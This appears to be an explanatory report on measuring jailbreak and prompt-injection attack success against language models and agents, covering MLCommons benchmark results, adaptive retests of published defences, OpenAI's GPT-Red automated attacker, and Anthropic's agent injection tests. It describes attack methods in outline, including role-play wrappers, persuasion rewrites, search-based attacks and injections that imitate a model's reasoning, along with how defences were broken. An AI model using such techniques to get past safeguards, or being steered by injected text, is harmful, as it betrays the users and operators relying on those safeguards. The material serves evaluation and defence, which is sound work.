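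A hypothetical example shows how much the judge's errors can add to the uncertainty. An evaluator allows 50 tries on each of 200 requests, and the judge reports at least one success on 84 of them. That is an ASR of 42%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 49% if the judge makes no mistakes. The evaluator then has people check 200 other requests attacked in the same way. They check whole requests rather than single responses because false positives build up over 50 tries. The judge had reported a success on 95 of the 100 requests where the attack really succeeded and on 10 of the 100 where it failed. Correcting for these errors gives an ASR of (42 − 10)/(95 − 10), or 38%, with an interval from 28% to 47%.

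## Safety lost under attack in the MLCommons benchmark

In October 2026, the benchmarking association MLCommons published the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which measures how often a model responds unsafely with and without an attack and reports the difference.

The developers tested eight open-weight models, three with at most 31 billion parameters and five larger. They used 264 harmful requests covering eleven types of harm, which they call hazards. Each model received every request both in plain form and altered by a jailbreak, for example into a role-play. The attacker sends a single message and can't see inside the model. The results cover eleven known jailbreaks. The developers implemented a twelfth but left it out because of a problem with the automated judge. They keep the exact attacks secret, partly so that companies can't tune their models to the test.

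The judge scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. *Legitimization* measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and *enablement* measures how much it helps someone carry it out. A response is unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale. One that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe. (For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.)

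### The resilience gap

The *resilience gap* is the amount of safety a model loses under attack:

resilience gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack.

Across all models, 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to attacked requests were unsafe. The safe-response rate therefore fell by 7.57 percentage points under attack, from 88.92% to 81.35%. Subtracting the plain unsafe rate from the attack success rate (ASR) gives the same result, because ASR here is the share of all attacked requests that led to an unsafe response.

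Two models with the same ASR can have very different gaps. Suppose both respond unsafely to 20% of attacked requests, but one does so for 2% of plain requests and the other for 18%. Their gaps are 18 and 2 percentage points. Attacks get around the first model's refusals, while the second model often fails without any attack.

A model can lose less safety under attack than another model and still be less safe. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Think responded safely to 97.3% of plain requests and 52.0% of attacked ones, a loss of 45.3 points. Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think lost only 32.9 points, but it was less safe both without attack (75.0%) and under attack (42.1%).

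The gap can also hide successful attacks, because some jailbreaks garble a request that the model would otherwise have answered. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 11 of 100 plain requests. An attack draws unsafe responses to 15 of the other 89 but makes 7 of the first 11 unintelligible. The model now gives 19 unsafe responses, so the gap is only 8 points even though the attack succeeded on 15 requests.

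### Results by model

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Since the overall gap was 7.57 points, the five larger models must have averaged about −0.5, so the overall figure describes neither group well. Among the larger models, GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

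Eight models are too few to show that size is the reason. The benchmark's developers picked popular models from one hosting service and tested no closed models. They also used one of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help generate one of the attacks and select the attack settings, which may have inflated that model's gap. With 264 plain requests, an unsafe rate of 11% has a margin of error of about four points, so a small gap like the one for GPT-OSS could be due to chance.

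### Results by hazard and attack type

The table gives the average unsafe-response rates over the eight models.

| Hazard | Under attack | Plain | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 16.67% | 1.56% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 17.85% | 3.65% | 14.20 |
| Non-violent crimes | 20.45% | 8.85% | 11.59 |
| Sex-related crimes | 16.87% | 7.29% | 9.58 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 14.78% | 5.21% | 9.57 |
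| Intellectual property | 22.66% | 14.06% | 8.60 |
| Defamation | 19.74% | 11.46% | 8.29 |
| Hate | 21.79% | 17.71% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 20.60% | 17.71% | 2.89 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 16.05% | 14.06% | 1.99 |
| Sexual content | 17.67% | 20.31% | −2.64 |

Violent crimes and suicide have almost the same ASR, but the gap is 15.11 points for violent crimes and 1.99 for suicide. Unsafe rates differ between hazards by up to 19 points without attacks, but by only 8 under attack. The attacks thus removed most of the extra protection that models had against requests about violence and weapons.

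Each plain rate comes from only 192 responses (24 requests to eight models), and the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses. The rate for sexual content has a margin of error of about six points, so its negative gap may be due to chance. The developers also caution that a high plain rate leaves less room for the gap to grow, but this can explain little of the difference, since the rate for sexual content could still have risen by almost 80 points.

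Role-play and template attacks had the highest average ASR, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that put the request in a wrapper or a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings, direct commands to override the rules, and small changes to the text had ASRs of 12.0% to 14.9%, slightly above the 11.08% for plain requests. The developers suggest that some models may have been unable to decode the encoded requests. If so, a more capable successor could be easier to attack with them.

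These profiles call for different fixes. When a model refuses plain requests but has a large gap, as with violent crimes, more training on plain requests is unlikely to help much. Its owner could instead train it on role-play versions of those requests, or screen its responses for harmful content. When the plain rate is high and the gap is small, the owner should improve ordinary refusals first. Owners need to run their own paired tests, because MLCommons considers the judge too unreliable to publish hazard results for individual models.

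*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the resilience gap, recommends setting a maximum gap for each hazard before release and retesting after every model update. An owner should also set a maximum ASR, because a model that is equally unsafe with and without attacks has a gap of zero.

### Models that looked safer under attack

The three negative gaps are surprising because none of the 39 systems in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* scored better under attack than without it, and 35 received a lower grade. The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the difference between their results does not show that models have improved.

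The new version's developers offer several explanations. The models may really be robust, or they may have failed to understand the transformed requests. They may also have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused regardless of its content. The judge may also have missed harmful responses that were encoded or disguised. The results do not show which explanation is right.

At least one of the three models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is not robust in general. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that it refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but that three other attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Its gap on those requests would be at least 98 points.

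A model can look robust because it refuses anything written in the form of a jailbreak. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a jailbreak detector flagged 78% of harmless requests placed inside a jailbreak wrapper. After training on such examples, it flagged none. An owner can check for this problem by putting harmless and harmful requests into the same wrappers. A model that refuses, for example, 90% of the harmful requests and 85% of the harmless ones is reacting mainly to the wrapper.

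MLCommons expects that refusing prompts in known jailbreak forms would block few useful answers. That is plausible for odd encodings but less so for role-play, which many people use for fiction. A model that relies on recognizing known forms may also fail against a new one.

### The judge compared with human raters

People labelled 859 responses to check the automated judge. It wrongly flagged 37.9% of the responses that people considered safe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. These error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, and this one flagged only 18.65% under attack. The usual correction for judge errors would therefore give a meaningless result. The labelled responses may have been unusually hard to judge, and they came from only 15 requests.

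The human labels are uncertain too. Nine people rated the same 40 responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Each of the remaining responses had only one rater.

If the judge had the same error rates with and without attacks, its errors would shrink the measured gap but could not create one. However, the developers found that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. Different error rates in the two conditions could create a false gap or hide a real one.

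### Three Claude models under four types of attack

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response as harmful. There were four types of attack:

- **TAP** has a language model write several versions of a request and develop the most promising ones over up to three rounds.
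- **PAIR** repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the target's refusals.
- **PAP** rewrites a request once, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority.
- **H4RM3L** applies fixed transformations, such as a cipher or a standard role-play.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
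| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| TAP and PAP combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

An average over all attempts would be misleading. For Opus 4.8 it would be 2.0%, less than a quarter of the rate for TAP, because 70% of the attempts used H4RM3L's ineffective transformations. Testing with TAP alone would also be misleading, because it would make Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 look equally robust. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message worked almost as often as a full search.

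The models' weaknesses also differ by type of harm. The next table combines the results of TAP and PAP, the two attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models. Some of the rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Criminal and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
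| Ethical and social harm | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Political and information harm | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

The models differ even more across the 55 subcategories. Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware, while the failure rates of both Fable models were close to zero. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Even Fable 5, the most robust model overall, failed on 21.7% of attempts involving misinformation, more than either of the other models. A company choosing a model for a coding tool should therefore weigh these results differently from one building a companion chatbot.

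Fable 5 had the lowest ASR however many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 had the highest when one judge's vote was enough, at 10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 had the highest when all five had to agree, at 4.11% against 1.37% for Opus 4.8.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model, months after testing the earlier Fable model, which also weakens the comparison between the two. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should raise all rates by a similar factor, whereas the PAP rate rose 18-fold and the TAP rate only 74%. This argument is not conclusive, because an attacker's better writing may help a single message, as in PAP, more than a search that can try again, as in TAP. But the ASR for child safety under TAP fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, which a stronger attacker would not explain. The model itself had probably changed, but how much less robust it became is uncertain.

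Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from not responding. It returned some text in only 56.1% of the attempts with TAP and PAP, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Counting only the attempts that received a response, the ASRs for TAP are 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The ASRs for PAP still differ widely, at 0.7%, 3.1% and 9.5% respectively. These adjusted rates are not a fair ranking either, because each model responded to a different set of prompts. Not responding is a good defence against harmful requests, but Franco did not test whether Fable 5 also fails to respond to harmless ones.

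### Longer conversations and harmless requests

A low ASR for single messages may not hold in longer conversations. Cisco tested 15 models on both. From single messages to longer conversations, the ASR rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by about 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. The MLCommons results therefore can't be used to predict how well a model will resist repeated attempts in one conversation. They also leave out attacks that adapt to the model.

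Tests that use only harmful requests also reward excessive caution, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR and a resilience gap of zero. Ordinary questions may not expose the problem. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences refused fewer than 1% of science, mathematics and programming tasks on average, but they raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look unsafe by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points.

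The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. An owner should still look at the two rates separately, because an overcautious model and a permissive one can get the same combined score.

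## Twelve language-model defences tested twice

The MLCommons benchmark runs the same attacks on every model, so it doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to a particular defence. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to retest twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates (ASRs) close to zero, but in the retest the ASR was above 90% for most of the twelve defences.

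### Results of the retest

The table shows ASRs for six of the defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent uses tools to handle emails, bookings and messages. A program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, so these ASRs don't depend on a language model's judgement.

| Defence | How it works | ASR, fixed attacks | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
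| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in outside text | 2% | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Screens outside text with a separate classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens outside text with a separate classifier | 0% | 71% |
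| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

The fixed-attack figures for spotlighting, sandwiching and MetaSecAlign are those originally reported. For PromptGuard, PIGuard and MELON, both figures come from Nasr and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On that model, even the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time against spotlighting, compared with 30% with no defence.

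The results also depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so every defence would have looked effective in a fixed test because of the model's own resistance. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time on the undefended model, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with spotlighting. These two defences therefore helped on this model, though Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these rates too.

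PIGuard had a relatively low ASR, but it made the agent much worse at ordinary tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 74% of these tasks without a defence and only 39% with PIGuard.

### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, and matched them to the defences:

- **Gradient attacks** need access to the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues used them on only one defence.
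- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. The attacking model had no safety training, and it made 32 series of five attempts on each test case.
- **Search** has a language model write new versions of the most promising earlier attempts, guided by another model's scores. It could use up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **Human attackers** competed for $20,000 in prizes.

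Human participants and the search attack both tried 29 of the scenarios. The participants together broke all 29, while the search attack broke 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people may have worked on a scenario that the search attack tried only once. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search attack.

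Single submissions succeeded far less often. In one scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of the participants' submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON thus raised the average number of submissions per success from about 9 to about 250. The effect was not consistent, and on one version of GPT-5 the success rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4% with the defence.

### Confidence intervals for fixed attack sets

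Suppose a defence stops 980 of 1,000 fixed attacks. The ASR is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. The interval describes how much the result would vary if the evaluator drew another 1,000 attacks from the same source. An adaptive attacker instead searches for attacks that get past the defence. With a million fixed attacks, the interval would shrink to between 1.97% and 2.03%, but the ASR under adaptive attack could still be 96%.

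A large number of tests can also include very few distinct attacks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, count more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attacker goals in AgentDojo. But the benchmark's standard attack presents every goal in the same hand-written wording. A confidence interval over these combinations therefore reflects differences between tasks and goals, but not between attack wordings, because only one wording was tested.

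Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at best fail to show that a defence is broken. This limit applies to adaptive tests as well as to attacks on image classifiers.

### How strong an attacker to assume

Real attackers may have far fewer advantages than the ones in this retest. They may not know which defence a company uses, and the company can block them if it notices repeated failed attempts. An attacker who gets only one try cannot adapt. Jain, Hartmann and Li tested 21 scenarios in *Adaptive Adversaries*, and the attacker's first message had an ASR of 0% to 1%.

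Practising on a different model may not help attackers much either. Hofer and colleagues developed prompt injections on small open-weight models and found that they didn't work on GPT-5. Attacks developed with access to GPT-5 had an ASR of about 5%, or 30% when the attacker had four independent attempts. Four attempts at 5% each can break at most 20% of tasks, so the two figures probably describe different versions of the attack. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the need for access to the target is still a meaningful barrier.

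In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object that Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, and that attacks involving people are hard to reproduce. They propose a weaker attacker that sees only whether an injection worked and doesn't know which defence is in place.

The reason to assume a strong attacker is that a defence stays the same while attackers study it, and their attacks will differ from those in any test set. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. Their results also suggest that keeping a defence secret and limiting attempts give only partial protection. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with full information. In the scenarios where the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries to the first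 success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. A limit of ten attempts per account would stop many of these attacks, but an attacker with a few dozen accounts could get around it.

The right assumption about attackers depends on the decision. A company estimating next month's losses should assume the attackers it faces now. Most of them seem to copy existing attacks, since a few templates account for most of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' web crawl. A filter that stops copied attacks can be worth deploying even if an expert could defeat it, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for this purpose.

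But even a few skilled attackers can change such an estimate. If a defence has an ASR of 2% against copied attacks and 96% against adaptive ones, adaptive attacks cause most of the successes once they make up just over 2% of all attacks. Assuming a strong attacker is safer when a company decides whether an agent may make payments or delete files without approval, because a single success could be very harmful. It is also the right assumption for a developer who claims that a defence is robust, since others may rely on that claim in settings the developer never tested.

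### GPT-Red

Human testing is slow and expensive, so OpenAI has tried to automate the adaptive attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI presented a much larger system, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe it in detail in *GPT-Red* (2026).

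GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by *self-play*, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as stealing simulated private data, and a place to insert its text, such as one email or search result. It tests drafts on a defending model, then submits a final version. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defending model earns one for resisting it and completing the user's task. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models.

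GPT-Red often used only a narrow set of tricks in early experiments with one defending model, but it learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses when there were several different ones.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from an earlier public competition, using GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. Part of this lead probably comes from GPT-Red's access to the target during the test. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without such access, and considerably better when it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not.

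GPT-Red also exposed weaknesses that common tests had missed. OpenAI's latest models had nearly perfect scores on widely used robustness tests, yet GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. One new type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red then attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation of it. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

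OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded afterwards. In a *direct* injection, a user writes a message to override the developer's instructions. In an *indirect* injection, an attacker plants the injection in content that the model reads. The 3.77% figure is from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

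| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | ASR |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 3.77% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning | 4.1% |
| Human-written injections from the competition | 0% |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row is the most informative about new attacks. For part of this test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded all agentic coding tasks from training. These rates may be somewhat too high, because some test cases were ambiguous or mislabelled.

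The low rates in the first two rows are weaker evidence because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker used in those tests. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the tests, but it had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. A different attacker might do much better, as AutoAttack did against image classifiers trained on a single weak attack. On the other hand, the indirect tests excluded OpenAI's protections outside the model, which would stop some attacks in a real product. GPT-Red had less training on images, longer conversations and jailbreaks, so its results are less informative about those.

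Fixed attacks are still useful once developers have adaptive ones. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that old weaknesses had not returned, and used its newest automated attackers to look for new weaknesses.

### Later tests and defences that held up

Other researchers have confirmed that several of the twelve defences are weak. *Revisiting JBShield* describes a separate test of Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model against jailbreaks. In that test, three changes to the attack from the original evaluation raised the ASR to 100%. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that AI coding assistants read the code of MELON and two other defences and wrote attacks that raised ASRs by up to 50–60%.

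Ma and colleagues' weaker attacker, which revises an injection only six times, also broke defences that had looked strong, though less often. These are its results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, where its ASR was 52.4% without any defence.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, weaker adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
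| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The ASR against PIGuard also depended on how fully the user specified the task. It was 17.3% when the request gave the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow outside content, such as a to-do list. An injection can look like an ordinary item on such a list, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions may miss it.

The defences that held up best limit what the agent can do, instead of trying to recognise attacks. Progent allows only tool calls that fit the user's request, and its ASR was 7.7% in the same test. ROPE and CaMeL track where information comes from, so that outside text cannot trigger a sensitive action. Both largely withstood the attack, although ROPE is Ma and colleagues' own defence. Progent and ROPE reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points, while CaMeL caused the largest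 reduction of all ten defences on four of five models.

In the original retest, Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They argue that such defences suit only a limited range of tasks. The twelve are therefore not a representative sample of all defences.

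Some evidence that a defence holds up is weak because the adaptive attack was poor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports preliminary results for a defence that works outside the model, with an ASR of 4.2% under a fixed attack and 2.6% under an adaptive one. An adaptive attacker can always reuse the fixed attack, so the lower rate suggests that the new attack was weaker or that the difference is due to chance. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack also did worse than the fixed one in a few cases, because they required every new injection to differ from the attack's starting examples.

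A simple check in ordinary software can work well when the owner knows exactly what to protect. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter that checked responses for secrets before the user saw them let none through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the 3/n rule would put the leak rate below 0.02% for attacks of that kind. But such a filter only protects information in the model's responses, so it would not stop an agent from sending money to the wrong account.

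## Prompt injection rates in AI agents

Anthropic publishes prompt injection rates in its system cards, the test reports that accompany its new models. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers agents that write code, operate a computer and browse the web. It gives attack success rates (ASRs) for single attempts and for whole scenarios, with and without safeguards. The single-attempt rates for one model, Mythos 5, range from 0% to 29.7%, so how robust it appears depends heavily on which rate is quoted.

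Most of the tables compare four models: Opus 5, its predecessor Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. The public version, Fable 5, is the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, June 2026).

### The tests

The security company Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark from attacks written in public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Each scenario gave them one place to write, such as the body of an email, and one harmful action to trigger. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker has to make it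 mark an email about a contract deadline as read. Participants could see the whole conversation up to their attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers rarely do.

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if it passed two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the action, and a language model checked whether the agent's reply kept the user unaware of it. An agent that deleted a file and then told the user would therefore count as having withstood the attack. This rule makes sense for actions that a user can undo, but it understates the risk from irreversible ones.

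In the competition, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or 3.2% of all attempts. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For the version in the July card, participants attacked 28 new scenarios, and the benchmark contains 1,130 of their attacks that had worked well across several models. These attacks are now fixed, so a success rate "within 15 attempts" describes an attacker who tries 15 attacks from this collection without learning from the failures.

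The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan sells. Shade makes 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios where the agent uses a graphical interface. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new models.

Anthropic built the browser test itself. It has 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, and the attacks come from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. According to Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1, the attacks were originally developed on Claude Opus 4.7.

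The coding and browser attacks were adapted to older models, so a new model may withstand them partly because it differs from those models. An attacker who could practise on the new model would probably do better. In other ways the tests are harsher than real life. Shade has the scenarios in advance, and nobody blocks it after repeated failures. Anthropic also chose browser scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack. The rates therefore apply only once an agent has read an injection, and a company still needs its own estimate of how often that happens.

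### Results by setting

The table shows the July results without safeguards and with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Each cell gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
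| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |

Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding but eight times as vulnerable in the browser, which the coding results alone gave no reason to expect. Mythos 5's browser rate is also 66 times its coding rate, but this doesn't show that browsing is 66 times as dangerous, because the browser attacks came from people and the coding attacks from a program, and the people and the program had practised on different models. Sonnet 5's browser rate is only three times its coding rate.

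The scenario counts are even harder to compare between settings, because the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding but only 10 in the browser. Mythos 5's browser result would look even worse if the red-teamers had also had 200 attempts per scenario there.

Extended thinking has no consistent effect either. It lowered Opus 4.8's rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. In computer use, the rates were similar, at 7.14% with thinking and 6.21% without. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. An owner who can switch thinking on or off should test both settings on the agent's actual work.

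The July card also has figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 without thinking, but those for coding and computer use are mislabelled. Gray Swan later found that thinking had been on in its Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking", because the default setting had changed. The mistake doesn't affect Opus 4.8, which belongs to an older generation.

### Results with safeguards

In coding and computer use, the safeguard is a set of *probes* that inspect tool output before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser, Anthropic tested *auto mode*, which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The next table shows the results of repeating the July tests with these safeguards on.

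| Model | Coding, probes | Computer use, probes | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (5 of 40) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.41% (11 of 40) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |

The probes cut the attack success rate in coding by about two thirds for three of the models but hardly at all for Mythos 5, where successes fell from about 36 to 33 in 8,000 attempts. Probes that work well for one model may therefore add little to another. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack on Mythos 5 rose from 8 to 11. With so few successes, chance largely decides which scenarios they fall in, so the rise doesn't mean that the probes do harm.

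Auto mode had a much larger effect. The number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 fell from 71 to zero, and the only successful attempt across all four models was against Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains that an attack has to get past two separate layers, one that checks incoming text and one that checks outgoing actions. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were independent, 1% would get through. But an attacker who knew about both layers could look for injections that fool both, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the red-teamers could practise against auto mode.

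The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on the zero in this table. By the 3/n rule, zero broken scenarios out of 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios, even for attacks of exactly this kind. Using the 1,290 attempts would give a tighter bound, but the ten attempts on each scenario are not independent. The zero also applies to the product, not to the model alone. For a company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 without anything like auto mode, 3.70% is a better starting estimate.

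### Attempts and scenarios

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts, or about 45 of 8,000. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, each would have had a 67% chance of at least one successful attack in 200 attempts, by the repeated-tries formula, and about 27 would have had one. Only 13 did, so the successes were concentrated in some of the scenarios. The table makes the same comparison for other July results without safeguards and with thinking. Success counts are calculated from the published rates.

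| Model and setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 45 of 8,000 | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 15 of 2,800 | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Opus 5, browser | 48 of 1,290 | 11 of 129 | 41 |
| Mythos 5, browser | 383 of 1,290 | 71 of 129 | 125 |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 12 of 1,290 | 9 of 129 | 12 |

Computer use is the extreme case, because all 15 successes against Opus 5 fell on a single scenario. The attacker succeeded there 7.5% of the time, which gives a 54% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The average across all 14 scenarios, 0.54%, is far too low for an owner whose agent does work similar to that scenario, and probably too high for everyone else. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5% in any one of them, assuming independent attempts.

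Sonnet 5's browser failures, by contrast, were spread across almost as many scenarios as possible. Its attack success rate per attempt is a quarter of Opus 5's, but the two models failed in nearly the same number of scenarios, 9 and 11. How much safer Sonnet 5 is depends on the attacker. Someone who plants one injection on a page that thousands of agents will read needs it to work often, and would do better against Opus 5. Someone who can try ten times against one company's agent needs only one success, so the two models are about equally vulnerable to that attacker.

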